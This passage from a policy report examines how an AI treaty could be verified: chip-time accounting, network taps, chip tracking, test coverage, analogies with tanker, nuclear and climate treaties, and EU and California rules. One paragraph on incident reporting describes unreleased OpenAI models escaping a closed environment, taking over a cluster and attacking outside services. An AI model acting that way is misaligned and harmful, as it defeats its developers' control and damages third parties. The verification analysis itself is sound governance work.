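| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they computed | Versions exist, but probably not secure enough against a hostile state |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared work | Research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
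| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely and may earn a reward | Usable now, effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable now, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence without the other state's help | Already in use in arms control, effectiveness unclear |

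Inspectors can check a company's declaration by accounting for its chips' time. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and runs for 30 days, which makes 300,000 chip-days. The company declares a training run that took 200,000 chip-days and customer service that took 90,000. Developers save snapshots of a model as they train it, so inspectors can pick a random stretch of the declared run and start from the snapshot before it. They then repeat the steps with the declared data and see whether they arrive close to the next snapshot. Analog sensors such as power meters help them judge whether the chips were idle for the remaining 10,000 chip-days. The inspectors then ask whether the unexplained chip-days would be enough for a large undeclared run.

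A company might fabricate snapshots that pass the check, so inspectors need further tests to detect them. Meters only estimate the work done, and the same percentage error can hide more of it in a larger data centre. Inspectors also need a place to repeat the work where neither side can spy or tamper. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme that combines special-purpose devices in ordinary data centres with one data centre that both parties have verified.

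Network taps would give more direct evidence. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that taps capture the traffic and that the company commit to a fixed record of it before anyone knows which parts inspectors will examine. Inspectors would then check random samples in rooms with no outside connection. Because the company could not predict the samples, it could not alter only the parts that would be checked. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper on the same problem, covers whether declarations of work are accurate and whether known data centres do undeclared work, but leaves hidden data centres to other methods.

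In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification. It judged none of the technologies mature and found that most of the promising ones were not yet working prototypes. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in late November, divides the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspectors and audits seem to belong to oversight, cryptographic evidence to proof, and devices in chips and data centres to infrastructure. Shih, Song and colleagues also say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing.

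Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so governments don't have to wait for all of it. Inspectors could visit data centres today, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. The Institute for Progress says that governments wanting a reliable agreement now would probably need intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting data centres down.

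Whistleblowers can also expose violations now, and a large AI project needs many people who could do so. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small, loyal group, and as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know what a project is doing.

#### Counting the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail. It draws on data from the research group Epoch AI, which used permits, company documents and satellite images to find the data centres that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch separately traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving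 roughly a million unaccounted for. Those chips aren't necessarily in a secret data centre, but their number gives a rough upper limit on the size of one.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find a facility with about 10,000 H100 chips, a widely used Nvidia model. Such a facility draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of its size, while smaller facilities use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets. This estimate rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. With deliberate concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten say, inspectors could not rule out even facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

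An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would pass a threshold of 10^25 operations in about a month. A facility near the limit of what satellites can reliably find could therefore train a model that the testing clause covers. The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth as many, so enforcing it would mean finding even smaller facilities.

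Scher and Thiergart would mainly track chips instead of searching for buildings. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced chips, and three firms make the special memory they need. If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory, they only have to search for hidden chips once, when the treaty begins. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and what for. The United States could introduce these checks in about a year to enforce its export controls, and they could also help to monitor an international agreement. They would be less useful for dealing with chips that have already gone missing.

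### What do clean tests prove if some models are missing?

In the earlier worked example, a clean result lowered the chance that a model had the forbidden capability from 20% to about 7%, assuming that inspectors saw every model.

Now suppose that inspectors never see half of the 200 capable models in every 1,000. They still see all 800 harmless ones, since nobody has a reason to hide those. Of the 100 capable models they test, they catch 70 and miss 30, so 130 escape notice, including the 100 they never see. As before, they wrongly flag 40 harmless models and clear 760. They therefore have no evidence against 890 models, and 130 of these, or about 15%, have the capability.

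If c is the share of capable models that inspectors see, the detection rate falls from s to c × s, here from 0.7 to 0.35, and the formula becomes:

P(capability | no positive test) = p(1 − cs) / [p(1 − cs) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With p = 0.2 and f = 0.05, it gives these results:

| Share of capable models that inspectors see | Test detects 70% | Test detects 95% | Test detects 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
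| All | 7% | 1.3% | 0% |
| 90% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Half | 15% | 12% | 12% |
| A quarter | 18% | 17% | 16% |

Better tests are very valuable when inspectors see every capable model. If they see only half, even a perfect test reduces the remaining chance from 15% to 12%. Governments that expect poor coverage would do better to spend money on finding chips than on improving biology tests.

The share of dangerously capable models that a state declares can also differ greatly from the share of all models it declares. A state that declares 19 of its 20 large models has declared 95% of them, but if the undeclared model is the only dangerous one, inspectors see no dangerous models.

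### Is the testing clause easier to verify than the ban?

Baker and colleagues find that rules as different as duties to test models, publish results or halt development require much of the same verification work, because inspectors always have to identify which models, data and code a developer used before they can check anything about them. They don't compare a testing duty with a ban on a capability. But if identifying the models is most of the work, replacing the ban with the testing clause may save inspectors little work, which would weaken the substitution claim.

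How much easier a testing clause is to verify than a ban on the capability depends on what the government has to show. To show that it tested a particular model, it needs to prove only what happened to that model, and Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can skip some of the checks for narrow positive claims of this kind. To show that it tested every large model, it also has to satisfy inspectors that there are no others, which takes all four checks. A ban on the capability takes the same four, plus a test good enough to reveal the capability. The testing clause is much easier to verify only if it covers a list of named models, which would leave out the secret models that rivals fear most.

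A breach of the testing clause is considerably easier to prove than a breach of the ban, although compliance is about as hard to prove under either. An inspector who discovers a large, untested model has found a violation of the testing clause, whatever the model can do. Under the ban, she would still have to test the model, and it might pass. A government planning a secret project would therefore have more to fear from discovery under the testing clause.

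### Reporting results and incidents

Every party can see whether test results were reported on time. Checking that the report is accurate means comparing it with the original records, which the company or its tester holds. A company could also run a test several times and report only the most reassuring score. Inspectors can guard against this if the treaty requires every run to be recorded in a log that nobody can later change, but they have to trust that no run went unrecorded.

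A duty to report incidents is harder to verify because it has no fixed timetable. If a government files no incident reports in a year, either there were no incidents or the government did not report them. The inspector cannot tell which without knowing whether any incidents occurred.

The victims of an AI incident sometimes have their own evidence of it. According to the Institute for Progress, copies of unreleased OpenAI models escaped in July 2026 from the closed environment in which the company was running them, took over one of its computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The owners of those services had evidence of the attack, so other governments could have learned of it without OpenAI's help. If the models had stayed inside the company's systems, the only evidence would have come from its staff and logs.

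Incentives make this worse, since a government that reports honestly will appear to have more accidents than one that stays silent. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe a proposed system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. A false or missing notice could matter greatly to them, and inspectors would depend heavily on whistleblowers and intelligence to discover one. Domestic law has the same weakness. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law on advanced AI, say the state will need to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

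### Limiting training compute

Under a limit on training compute, inspectors need to know only how many operations were used to train a model. The data centre's owner holds all the evidence of this: how many chips ran, for how long and what they were doing. Inspectors would use the accounting methods described above to check whether the owner's figures are consistent.

Scher and Thiergart consider limiting the connections between chips especially promising, because inspectors would need neither the company's code nor its weights. Chips must exchange enormous amounts of data with one another to train a large model, but they send out only a little text to answer a customer's question. Inspectors could therefore group chips into blocks of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each block and very slow ones to the outside. The blocks could still serve customers but would be inefficient for a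 large training run. Existing equipment would probably need only minor changes, although inspectors would have to enter the building and make sure that nobody rewired it.

It is harder to tell from a distance what chips are doing. Power use offers clues, but Scher and Thiergart doubt these clues would be reliable if a government tried to disguise the work. Developers are also learning to spread training across several smaller sites, so inspectors may have to monitor data centres that look too small to matter. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for months.

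Even if the accounting works, an inspector verifying a compute limit has to trust that all chips have been declared, just as she depends on complete declarations under the testing clause. But she doesn't have to judge the quality of a test, so the limit is easier to verify than a testing duty with the same coverage.

### Why due diligence is the hardest duty to verify

The prevention clause does not list specific measures for inspectors to check. They can read the state's laws, count the staff at its AI agency, and look up how often it has refused a licence or fined a company. But they cannot say whether the state has done everything it should have, because that depends on what else it could reasonably have done.

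Much of the evidence is also inside the government. Diligence depends partly on what officials knew about a risk and when. Records of this may be secret, and monitoring tools such as network taps and power meters cannot show that a minister ignored a warning.

Two inspectors with full access to the same files could still disagree about whether a state took the required measures, because the standard depends on the state's resources, the seriousness of the risk and the progress of science. The same conduct could be enough in one country but not in another. Courts can judge this after hearing both sides, but a rival government deciding whether to keep complying with the treaty needs an answer sooner.

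Governments can make the duty easier to check by having each party write down what it intends to do. California's SB 53 takes this approach with companies. According to Singer and colleagues, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies can verify their claims. Under a treaty, each state could likewise publish a plan, and inspectors could compare its conduct with the plan. Inspectors would then have specific measures to verify, but each state would have chosen its own, and a modest plan is easy to keep. Singer and colleagues note that California still has to decide how detailed companies' plans should be.

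### Does inspection favour the more secretive state?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that an AI treaty would restrain the United States but not China. They say companies in the United States and allied countries would mostly comply because the rule of law generally supports domestic enforcement of treaties, but they expect the Chinese Communist Party to ensure that Chinese companies did not. They also doubt that inspectors would have anything to inspect, since the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". They think companies' secrecy about their technology makes effective verification impossible. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny its rivals advanced chips.

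If domestic courts enforce a treaty in only one country, that is a strong argument against a treaty without inspections but a weaker one against a treaty with them, because inspections are meant to find out what the other country's courts won't reveal. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a workable pact would set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and would not require trust.

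As Dodge and Hochberg point out, inspectors can't see a model switch from legal work to fraud, so a rule against certain uses would be very hard to verify. But the testing clause and a compute limit apply to making models, which at large scale occupies thousands of chips for months. Dodge and Hochberg call hardware the most visible bottleneck in AI, and their own policy depends on chips being controllable. They add that current controls leak, citing three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in 2025 over servers containing restricted chips. Such leaks would weaken a treaty, but they would also weaken the export controls that Dodge and Hochberg prefer.

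The usual reply to concerns about secrecy is that a state can prove something about its data without revealing the data. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, explains that one party can run an agreed program on private data and show the other only the result, while letting the other confirm that the program and the data were the right ones. The United States and China could check each other's compliance this way without giving up their secrets. Dong, a Chinese scholar, similarly says in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without disclosing a model's weights or data. The mathematics is sound, but the cryptography would run on chips and devices that a hostile government might compromise, so the reply depends on hardware that engineers have not yet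 finished.

The methods that inspectors could use today rely largely on people and public records, which reveal more about an open society than a closed one. An American engineer can talk to a journalist or a lawyer at some risk to her career, while a Chinese engineer may risk prison. American companies file permits and financial reports that anyone can read. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet staff in person, partly to stop governments from suppressing whistleblowers, but a government would have to agree to the meetings and then refrain from punishing anyone. Devices in data centres would reduce this imbalance.

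*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of the lessons of nuclear treaties for AI verification, concludes that certain preparations would reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that states have managed before. One is to develop secure and affordable ways to check hardware. Another is to build an incomplete verification system early, with enough legal authority and precedent that governments can close its gaps quickly once they have the political will.

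## What did other treaties gain and lose by requiring measures?

For decades, governments have written treaties and national laws that require measures. The rules on oil tankers, nuclear material, greenhouse gases and factory waste are old enough to have a track record. Any lessons for AI must be drawn by analogy, and some of the analogies are closer than others.

### Oil from tankers

A tanker that has unloaded its oil is too light to sail safely, so it takes on seawater as ballast. Until the 1950s, captains pumped this water into the empty cargo tanks, rinsed the other tanks with more seawater, and dumped the oily mixture overboard before reaching the next port. About 0.4% of a cargo clings to the tank walls, or 400 tons of oil on an average voyage. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that tankers released at least a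 million metric tons a year this way. Intentional discharges put about twice as much oil into the sea as accidents did.

States began by limiting how much oil ships could discharge. A 1954 convention did this, but enforcement was weak. Its 1973 successor, known as MARPOL, set three limits. Within 50 miles of a coast, a captain could leave no visible trace of oil. Farther out, he could release at most 60 litres per mile. Over a whole ballast voyage, he could release at most 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity, or less than 7 tonnes for a ship with a capacity of 100,000 tonnes.

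These limits fix an outcome, and few people could check whether ships met them. Aircraft and naval patrols could spot a slick, but someone still had to link it to a ship. U.S. Naval Institute (1976) asked how a port as busy as Kobe could tell which ship entering its harbour had caused the pollution. Outside the coastal zone, only the state where the ship was registered could prosecute. Inspectors in oil-exporting ports could catch a breach of the voyage limit, because a tanker that arrives with clean tanks must have emptied them at sea. But those ports had little reason to delay the ships that carried their exports.

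MARPOL also specified measures by requiring tankers to have certain equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches the oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water, and the crew unloads the washings with the rest of the cargo. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated ballast tanks, and later ones needed both.

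Ronald Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) compares how tankers responded to the equipment requirements and the discharge limits. By 1991, 94% of tankers built before 1980 and 98% of newer ones had the required equipment. No equivalent figure exists for the discharge limits because most discharges happened out of sight, but Mitchell judged compliance with them to be dramatically lower. Both rules applied to the same countries over the same years, and owners had strong financial reasons to break either, so he attributes the difference to how the rules were designed.

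Tanker owners complied with the equipment rules despite having opposed them and despite the cost. Separate ballast tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to each voyage, with no economic return to the owner. Careful handling of the oily water could save $17,000 a voyage in recovered oil, though the oil on an independent owner's ship usually belonged to somebody else. Oil companies had helped to propose the discharge limits, while most shipping states had opposed the equipment rules.

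#### Why the equipment rule worked

An inspector in any port could see whether a ship had the tanks, even long after the voyage on which they mattered. If the tanks were missing, the port's government could prosecute or detain the ship, and a detained tanker loses money every day. The United States went further by closing its waters to tankers without the equipment, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 1-81* (1981) set out how inspectors should enforce the rules.

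An owner who wanted to evade the equipment rule also needed a shipyard to build the illegal tanker, a classification society (a private body that certifies ships) to approve it, and an insurer to cover it. A captain could dump oily water at night without their help. Mitchell concludes that the equipment rule prevented violations, whereas the discharge limits could at best deter them.

It also took away the occasion to pollute. A captain whose ballast is clean has almost no oily water to get rid of, and dumping what he has saves him little. The National Research Council's *Oil in the Sea III* (2003) gives figures from which one can work out roughly how much cargo oil a single crude tanker released in a year at the end of the 1990s:

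| Crude tanker | Crew keeps the discharge rules | Monitoring equipment fails or the crew bypasses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate ballast tanks | 0.08 tonnes | 38 tonnes |
| Ballast carried in cargo tanks | about 8 tonnes | about 500 tonnes |

These are modelled estimates, with pessimistic assumptions about ships that broke the rules. They suggest that the tanks cut pollution about a hundredfold for compliant ships and about thirteenfold for rule-breaking ones. Conduct still mattered, since a rule-breaking ship with the tanks released more than four times as much as a compliant ship without them. The council assumed that 90% to 99% of tankers complied, depending on their size. On those assumptions, about 8% of tankers broke the rules, and they released about 80% of the estimated 36,437 tonnes that came from all tankers in a year.

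Even that total is a small fraction of the earlier million tons. The treaty may not explain the whole decline, because oil prices rose after 1973 and gave cargo owners another reason to save oil. There is also some physical evidence of a decline. The National Academies' *Oil in the Sea IV* (2022) cites a study that found fewer tar balls in the Sargasso Sea than in the 1960s and 1970s and linked the change partly to the conventions. The report estimates that tankers' cargo operations released 1,730 tonnes in 2020, down from 7,400 in the 2003 report. Both figures assume that every ship complies, because nobody has data on how many do not.

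#### What it left open

The equipment rules took effect slowly. Roughly a third of crude tankers still carried ballast in their cargo tanks in 1999, two decades after the rules were written, because the treaty let older ships use crude oil washing instead. The rules were also hard to negotiate. Shipping states accepted them largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost more. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, attributes the stronger regime to the United States, which replaced Britain as the leading advocate and had far more power over other states.

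The rules also covered only one source of oil. Ships' engines produce oily waste too, and MARPOL requires ships to run it through approved filters before discharging it. An inspector can find a filter on board just as she can find a ballast tank. But the filter works only if the crew uses it, and an engineer can fit a pipe that sends the waste straight to the sea. In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to pay a $40 million penalty for this kind of dumping.

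*The State of Shipping and Oceans* (2023), by the environmental campaign group Seas At Risk, attributes 90% of the oil that ships discharge to deliberate illegal dumping of residues from routine operations, and calls prosecutions rare. In 2002 the OECD cited a study that put illegal routine discharges at around 300,000 tonnes a year, more than eight times the Exxon Valdez spill. That is far above the National Research Council's figure for tankers' cargo oil. The two estimates cover different things and neither rests on direct measurement, but both indicate that most of the remaining discharges are illegal.

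### Nuclear safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, combines a ban on an outcome with a required measure. Article II forbids states without nuclear weapons to manufacture or otherwise acquire them. Article III obliges the same states to accept safeguards, the inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Each state declares its material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and compare each plant's records with what they find.

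Iraq had accepted these safeguards. Inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year, and in November 1990 they confirmed that all the declared reactor fuel was there. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, the step that can turn it into bomb material. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq had also planned a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from the declared fuel, but the war interrupted it.

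The safeguards had worked as designed on the material that Iraq declared, but they provided almost no evidence of whether its declarations were complete. The IAEA had the power to demand special inspections elsewhere but had never used it to look for an undeclared site.

In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol to fill the gap. A state that accepts it declares much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit places beyond the declared plants, generally with 24 hours' notice, and can take swabs that reveal traces of enriched uranium. But the protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, Egypt and Syria have not, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

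For a state with only the basic agreement, the IAEA concludes each year that the *declared* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. For just over seventy states, it concludes that *all* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, after a broader evaluation that requires the protocol. After more than fifty years of inspections, those states make up fewer than half of the treaty's members.

A breach of the duty to declare was still easier to prove than a breach of the ban. The NPT permits enrichment for peaceful purposes, and Iraq had not finished a bomb, so proving that it had broken Article II meant showing what the uranium was for. An undeclared enrichment plant broke the safeguards agreement whatever its purpose, and in July 1991 the IAEA's board found Iraq in non-compliance on that basis. Similarly, a government found to have a large untested AI model would be in breach of the testing clause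 whatever the model's purpose.

Detection did not guarantee that anyone could stop a programme. In 1992 samples taken in North Korea suggested it had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. The IAEA demanded a special inspection, and North Korea refused. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen or twenty-five within about a decade. It is hard to know how much of the difference is due to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because alliances and cost also discouraged governments, and some that signed may never have wanted a bomb. Safeguards probably helped those governments reassure their neighbours, but they did less to stop the few governments determined to cheat.

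Some nuclear agreements have required physical measures as well as inspections. Under the 2015 deal with six powers, Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. This delay came from the physical state of Iran's equipment and stocks, so it did not depend on inspectors detecting a violation. But Iran could rebuild its stocks, and it began to in 2019, after the United States had left the deal.

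### Kyoto's targets and Paris's efforts

The Kyoto Protocol is the main test of an obligation of result that states could verify. It required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen examined the final figures in a 2016 paper and found that all 36 countries that took full part complied. Only nine had emitted more than their allowance, and they covered the excess with credits or allowances from elsewhere, as the protocol permitted.

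World emissions rose anyway, from about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 1990 to 49 billion in 2010, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, Canada withdrew before it had to show compliance, and China and India had no targets under it.

Even the participants' good record owed a lot to luck. Together they beat their target by about 2.4 billion tonnes a year. Countries such as Russia and Ukraine had allowances they did not need because their industry had collapsed after 1990, and Shishlov and colleagues put this "hot air" at 2.2 billion. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) estimated that a Kyoto target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7% but left its carbon footprint, which includes emissions from making the goods it imports, unchanged. Some of the pollution had apparently moved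 abroad.

Before Kyoto existed, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) warned in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* against reading too much into records like this. They describe a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts and finds that an orchestra with fewer rehearsals makes no more mistakes. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra has chosen easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, so high compliance may show only that a treaty required little. The better measure is the treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

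Deeper treaties, which require larger changes in behavior, need more enforcement because they make cheating more tempting. In one model by Downs and colleagues, two states start with tariffs of 100% and can punish a violation by raising tariffs again. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% tariff cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. An agreement between rivals to halt the most advanced AI training would be very deep, so good compliance with shallow AI rules would be poor evidence that a halt would hold.

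The tanker record is more impressive by the same test. Owners had to spend millions on tanks they did not want, so an easy rule cannot fully explain compliance of 94% to 98%.

#### What a duty of effort buys

The Paris Agreement replaced fixed allocations with national plans and a duty to pursue measures, which the ICJ classed as an obligation of conduct. Early commentators had disagreed about whether that duty was binding. According to Mayer's survey, Daniel Bodansky read the provision as an aim and not a legal obligation, whereas Lavanya Rajamani read it as a binding duty of conduct with a good-faith expectation of results.

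Mayer argues that obligations of conduct address a real difficulty and can promote both ambition and participation, and are not merely the result of reluctant states weakening a treaty. A government that would breach the treaty by missing its target has a reason to offer one it is sure to meet. If the treaty requires only an honest attempt, the government can aim higher, and a state that would never accept a binding cap may join.

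The record supports him on participation. Nearly every state joined the Paris Agreement, including China, India and, until its withdrawal, the United States. The evidence on ambition is less clear. In 2015 analysts expected the pledges to lead to around 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected 2.3 to 2.5°C if states carried out their pledges in full, and 2.8°C under their existing policies. Much cheaper solar panels and batteries explain part of the improvement, and nobody can say how much of it came from the treaty. Global emissions still reached a record 57.7 billion tonnes in 2024.

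States were also slow to take a step that everyone could check. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, found that only 13 of the 195 parties had submitted new plans by the February 2025 deadline. Most of the large emitters filed or announced theirs later that year. Governments that missed the deadline got some bad publicity but faced few other consequences.

Duties of effort also remain vague. Mayer finds in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation* that the content of the parallel duty in customary law is unclear even after the ICJ's opinion.

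His defence seems weaker for the pathogen rule than for climate rules. Emissions add up, so a country that aims for a 50% cut and achieves 40% has still done most of the good it intended. A government that stops nine of ten companies from building a pathogen-capable model may have removed much less than nine-tenths of the danger, because one widely copied model could be enough to cause the harm. The argument about cost applies better to AI, because no government knows what an AI rule will cost its economy in ten years, and a duty that adapts to circumstances would be easier to accept.

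### Rules that require a plan

Domestic regulators have tried a lighter approach, requiring a company to study its own risks and write a plan to reduce them. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called this "management-based regulation" in a 2003 article. Technology-based rules require specific equipment, as MARPOL does for ballast, and performance-based rules require a specific result, as MARPOL does for discharges. Management-based rules apply earlier, when the company is still deciding what to do.

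Coglianese and Lazer discuss food safety, chemical accidents and toxic waste. Under American food safety rules, for instance, a meat plant must identify the points at which contamination can occur and write down how it will control them. They argue that this approach suits industries whose companies differ a lot and whose results regulators cannot easily measure. Both conditions hold for advanced AI. They also warn that unless a company's interests roughly match the public's or the regulator watches it closely, the company may plan for its own benefit or write a plan it never uses.

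In 2007, Lori Bennear measured the effect of laws in fourteen American states that required plants to plan how to prevent pollution. Some of these laws did not require a plant to carry out its plan. Using data on about 31,000 plants, she compared changes in toxic releases in states with and without a planning law. Plants that had to plan cut their reported releases by nearly 30%, a large effect for a rule that mostly required paperwork. She could detect the effect for only about six years after a state adopted its law.

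A plausible explanation is that planning helped managers find savings they had overlooked. Wasted chemicals cost money, so a manager who discovers a leak will usually fix it without being told to. Once managers have made the cheap improvements, they will find few others by planning again.

The plants also reported their own releases, and only above certain thresholds. In a later study of Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the apparent decline in reported releases could be due to the thresholds, because a plant that falls just below one drops out of the data even though it still pollutes. An AI treaty that counted only models above a compute threshold could record a false decline for the same reason.

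Planning for rare disasters can be much worse than this. A company can keep a bad disaster plan for decades before anyone finds out, whereas a plant manager learns every month whether waste has gone down. Before the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, regulators had accepted several oil companies' spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico that discussed protecting walruses, which do not live there.

### Which AI measures would secure the outcome?

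The tanker rules worked best where the required measure physically changed what could happen. Safeguards let inspectors observe nuclear material, but their effect depended on what the inspectors saw and how governments responded. Pollution plans depended on companies acting on them. Proposed AI measures can be sorted into the same three groups, although no government has tried most of them at scale.

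| AI measure | What it does | Nearest earlier case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow connections between blocks of chips | Secures: makes a large training run impractical | Separate ballast tanks |
| Removing dangerous biology from the training data | Partly secures: keeps some knowledge out of the model | Separate ballast tanks |
| Filters on a released model | Secures only while the company keeps them on | Oily-waste filters |
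| Capability evaluations | Observes | Nuclear safeguards |
| Chip counts, network taps and power meters | Observes | Nuclear safeguards |
| Incident reports | Observes, after the event | Nuclear safeguards |
| Company risk frameworks and national AI plans | Plans | Pollution-prevention laws |

The testing clause is a measure for observation, since testing does not change the model. Most of the verification tools that Baker and colleagues describe are also for observation, so a treaty made up only of such tools would resemble the NPT without Article II.

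Limits on the connections between chips are more like the ballast tank requirement, because they hinder large training runs even when nobody is monitoring. But a company can rewire a data centre far more easily than an owner can rebuild a ship. The limits also restrict only the size of training runs, a proxy for dangerous capability, whereas the tank requirement dealt directly with the problem of oily ballast.

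Data filtering targets the capability more directly. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed texts about biological threats from the training data of several models. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, and showed no loss of other abilities. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the question, as a search tool might. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is very small by today's standards, and larger models may be better at working out what their developers left out. An inspector would also have to confirm that a company had used the filtered data and had not trained the model further afterwards.

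If filtering held up at scale, it might also make the ban easier to negotiate. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, observes that states may ban a harmful activity when a reasonably cheap alternative exists and settle for restraining its growth when none does. A model just as useful for everything except making pathogens would be such an alternative. No such substitute is in sight for superintelligence, because people want the same general ability that campaigners fear.

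Mitchell also warns that a design that works well in one setting may work badly in another. He quotes a comparison in which the ozone treaty was much easier to enforce than the treaty on endangered animals, because few factories made ozone-destroying chemicals while millions of people could smuggle animals. AI development has features of both. Few companies can make the most advanced chips or afford the largest training runs, so at that stage a government could require equipment much as port states did with tankers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with modest hardware can modify it, and the number of people to watch is closer to that in the smuggling case.

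## What can still go wrong in AI when every required measure is taken?

The European Union and California already require AI developers to take measures against severe risks. Their laws bind companies, whereas a treaty would bind states, but they are similar enough to the testing and prevention clauses to show what can still go wrong when such duties are met. More concrete evidence came in 2026, when developers that were testing their models and publishing the results also disclosed serious failures.

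### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can contest this. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These rules took effect in August 2025.

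A code of practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. Companies can choose whether to sign, and those that do can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

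| | EU code, safety chapter | SB 53, large developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Write a safety framework and keep it current | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Testing | Test for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Explain in the framework how the company assesses catastrophic risk |
| Reporting on a model | Report to the EU's AI Office, normally before release | Publish a report by the day of release, with a summary of the risk assessment |
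| Reporting incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| What the company decides | How much risk is acceptable | Which thresholds to use, and what to do when a model crosses one |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Neither law has had much time to build an enforcement record. The European Commission could not fine developers under these rules until 2 August 2026. It can now also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties, and the state office that receives incident reports does not have to start publishing anonymised summaries until 2027. A $1 million fine is also very small for these companies. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI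 policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who says Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion of computing power. Calvin also objects that Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law.

### Dangerous results without consequences

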